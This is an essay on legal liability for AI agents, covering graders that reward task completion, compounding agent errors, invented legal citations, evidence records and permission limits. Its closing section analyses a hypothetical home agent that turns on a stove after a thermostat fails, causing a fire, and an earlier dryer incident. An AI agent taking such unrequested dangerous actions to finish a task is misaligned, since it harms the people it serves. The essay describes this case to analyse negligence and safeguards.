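A developer can foresee part of this problem because it chooses the grader. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes artificial environments in which an automatic grader checks only whether the agent finished the task. The agent is then rewarded for finishing even when a person would want it to stop. Even a developer that doesn't know how the training text differs from a customer's request can read the grader's rules and see what they leave out.

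### Agents that change their own inputs

Each word a language model writes becomes part of its next input, whereas a classifier's answer does not change the next photograph it is given. An agent's actions also change files, bank accounts and physical surroundings. An early mistake can therefore put the agent in a situation that its developer never tested.

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to finish a job. Its developer tests each step separately, using records of jobs that went well, and finds an error rate of 1 percent. That suggests an average of half an error per job. But suppose that after its first error, the agent is in unfamiliar circumstances, where it gets 20 percent of the remaining steps wrong. It will take about 39.5 steps on average under familiar conditions and 10.5 under unfamiliar ones, so the expected number of errors is

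$$39.5 \times 0.01 + 10.5 \times 0.20 \approx 2.5$$

That is five times the developer's estimate. Testing whole jobs from beginning to end would have revealed the difference.

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to explain invented legal cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. The paper represents each kind of text as a short list of numbers. At each step, its simplified model produces the kind of text that best matches a weighted average of everything so far. Given some facts and an unsettled legal question, the model repeats two facts, gives six correct passages and then invents a case.

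In this model, correct text leads to the fabrication. Leaving the weights aside, each correct passage adds 0.64 to the score for more correct text but 0.72 to the score for a fabrication, so the fabrication score eventually becomes the higher of the two. But the researchers chose those numbers, and real language models are far more complicated. The calculation illustrates why a lawyer should keep checking citations after the first few turn out to be real, but it can't predict when a commercial model will invent one.

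### What each side can prove

If nobody can state the training distribution, neither the developer nor an injured person can easily show that an input lay outside it. The outcome of a case may then depend on who has the burden of proof. Under the European development-risks defense, the developer has it, so doubt about the training data counts against the developer.

In a negligence claim, the injured person has the burden of proof, but they do not have to prove that the prompt was out of distribution. A court can often decide whether the type of harm was foreseeable, and whether the developer took reasonable care, without settling that question. Other records will usually help the court more than evidence about whether the prompt was out of distribution.

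| Record | What it helps to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Which uses the developer considered and forbade | Users may ignore it or find it too vague to follow |
| List of tested tasks | Which failure rates the developer measured | The rates may not hold for other tasks or outside tests |
| Permission limits | Which actions an agent could take, whatever the input | Permitted actions can still cause harm |
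| Record of known failures | Which types of failure the developer knew about | It omits failures that nobody noticed |

A usage policy is the weakest protection. A developer that forbids "medical use" has shown that it foresaw medical use. If it takes no other precaution, it is in much the same position as a carmaker that puts a limit in the manual and doesn't enforce it. A list of tested tasks is more informative, but Schwarzer and Niekum showed that tests that lack a rare kind of prompt can badly understate the risk.

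Records of known failures become more useful over time. Courts in several countries have dealt with invented legal citations, and Restrepo and colleagues cite one American brief with nearly thirty defective citations. The American Bar Association has told lawyers to understand the limits of AI tools before using them. Lawyers and developers can no longer plausibly claim to be surprised by an invented case, whatever the training data contained.

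For agents, permission limits are probably the best of the four, because they don't require anyone to predict the input. An agent limited to three purchases a day of at most $100 each cannot spend more than $300 a day, whatever the prompt. Such limits work like an enforced operational design domain, except that they restrict actions instead of conditions. They also make the agent less useful, so a developer has to decide which actions are dangerous enough to justify them.

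### A kitchen fire, step by step

Abungu imagines an agent that controls a home's thermostat, kitchen appliances and electric stove. While the resident is asleep, the agent turns on the stove, which ignites something nearby, and the resident suffers burns and smoke inhalation. Suppose the resident had asked the agent to have the kitchen warm by six in the morning, and the thermostat stopped responding at five. The company selling the agent says nobody could have predicted how it would handle this request in this house.

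Investigators first secure the version of the model that failed, the company's instructions to it, its permissions and the log of its actions. According to the log, the agent tried the thermostat eight times and then turned on the stove. The broken thermostat is a promising explanation, because every device worked in the simulated homes the company used for training and testing. The wording of the request was also new, but that explains little.

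The agent's choices are partly random, so to check this, the investigators restart it 200 times from the moment before the thermostat failed. The agent turns on the stove in 12 of these runs, or 6 percent. In another 200 runs with a working thermostat, it never does. The agent may have learned from its training to finish tasks by any available means. The investigators could test this explanation with further runs, adding an instruction that reporting a failure is acceptable. If the stove then stays off, that would support the explanation but not prove it.

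The company could have estimated the rate before release. In 50 simulated mornings with a broken thermostat, it would have had a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.94⁵⁰) of seeing the stove come on at least once. Household devices often lose their connection, so this is an ordinary test that doesn't require hindsight. The investigators also search the company's field reports. An earlier case in which the agent ran an empty clothes dryer to warm a laundry room would be a precursor, unlike a mistaken grocery order, because a rule against substituting one appliance for another would address both the dryer and the stove incidents.

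For a negligence claim, the type of harm is a fire from an unattended stove, which is foreseeable to any company that lets software control one. The company could have required somebody in the kitchen to confirm before the stove came on. Because the resident was asleep, nobody would have confirmed, so this would have prevented the fire even if nobody had thought about broken thermostats. Some customers would find the requirement annoying, but that burden is small compared with the risk of a house fire.

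The company would have a much better defense if it had included this safeguard and the resident had switched it off after a clear warning. If the company bought the model from another developer, that developer might argue that it had no reason to expect anyone to connect the model to a stove. This argument would be weak if the developer had advertised the model for controlling household appliances. It would be even weaker if the developer's tests had shown the model choosing dangerous substitutes when a tool failed, and the developer had not told its customers.
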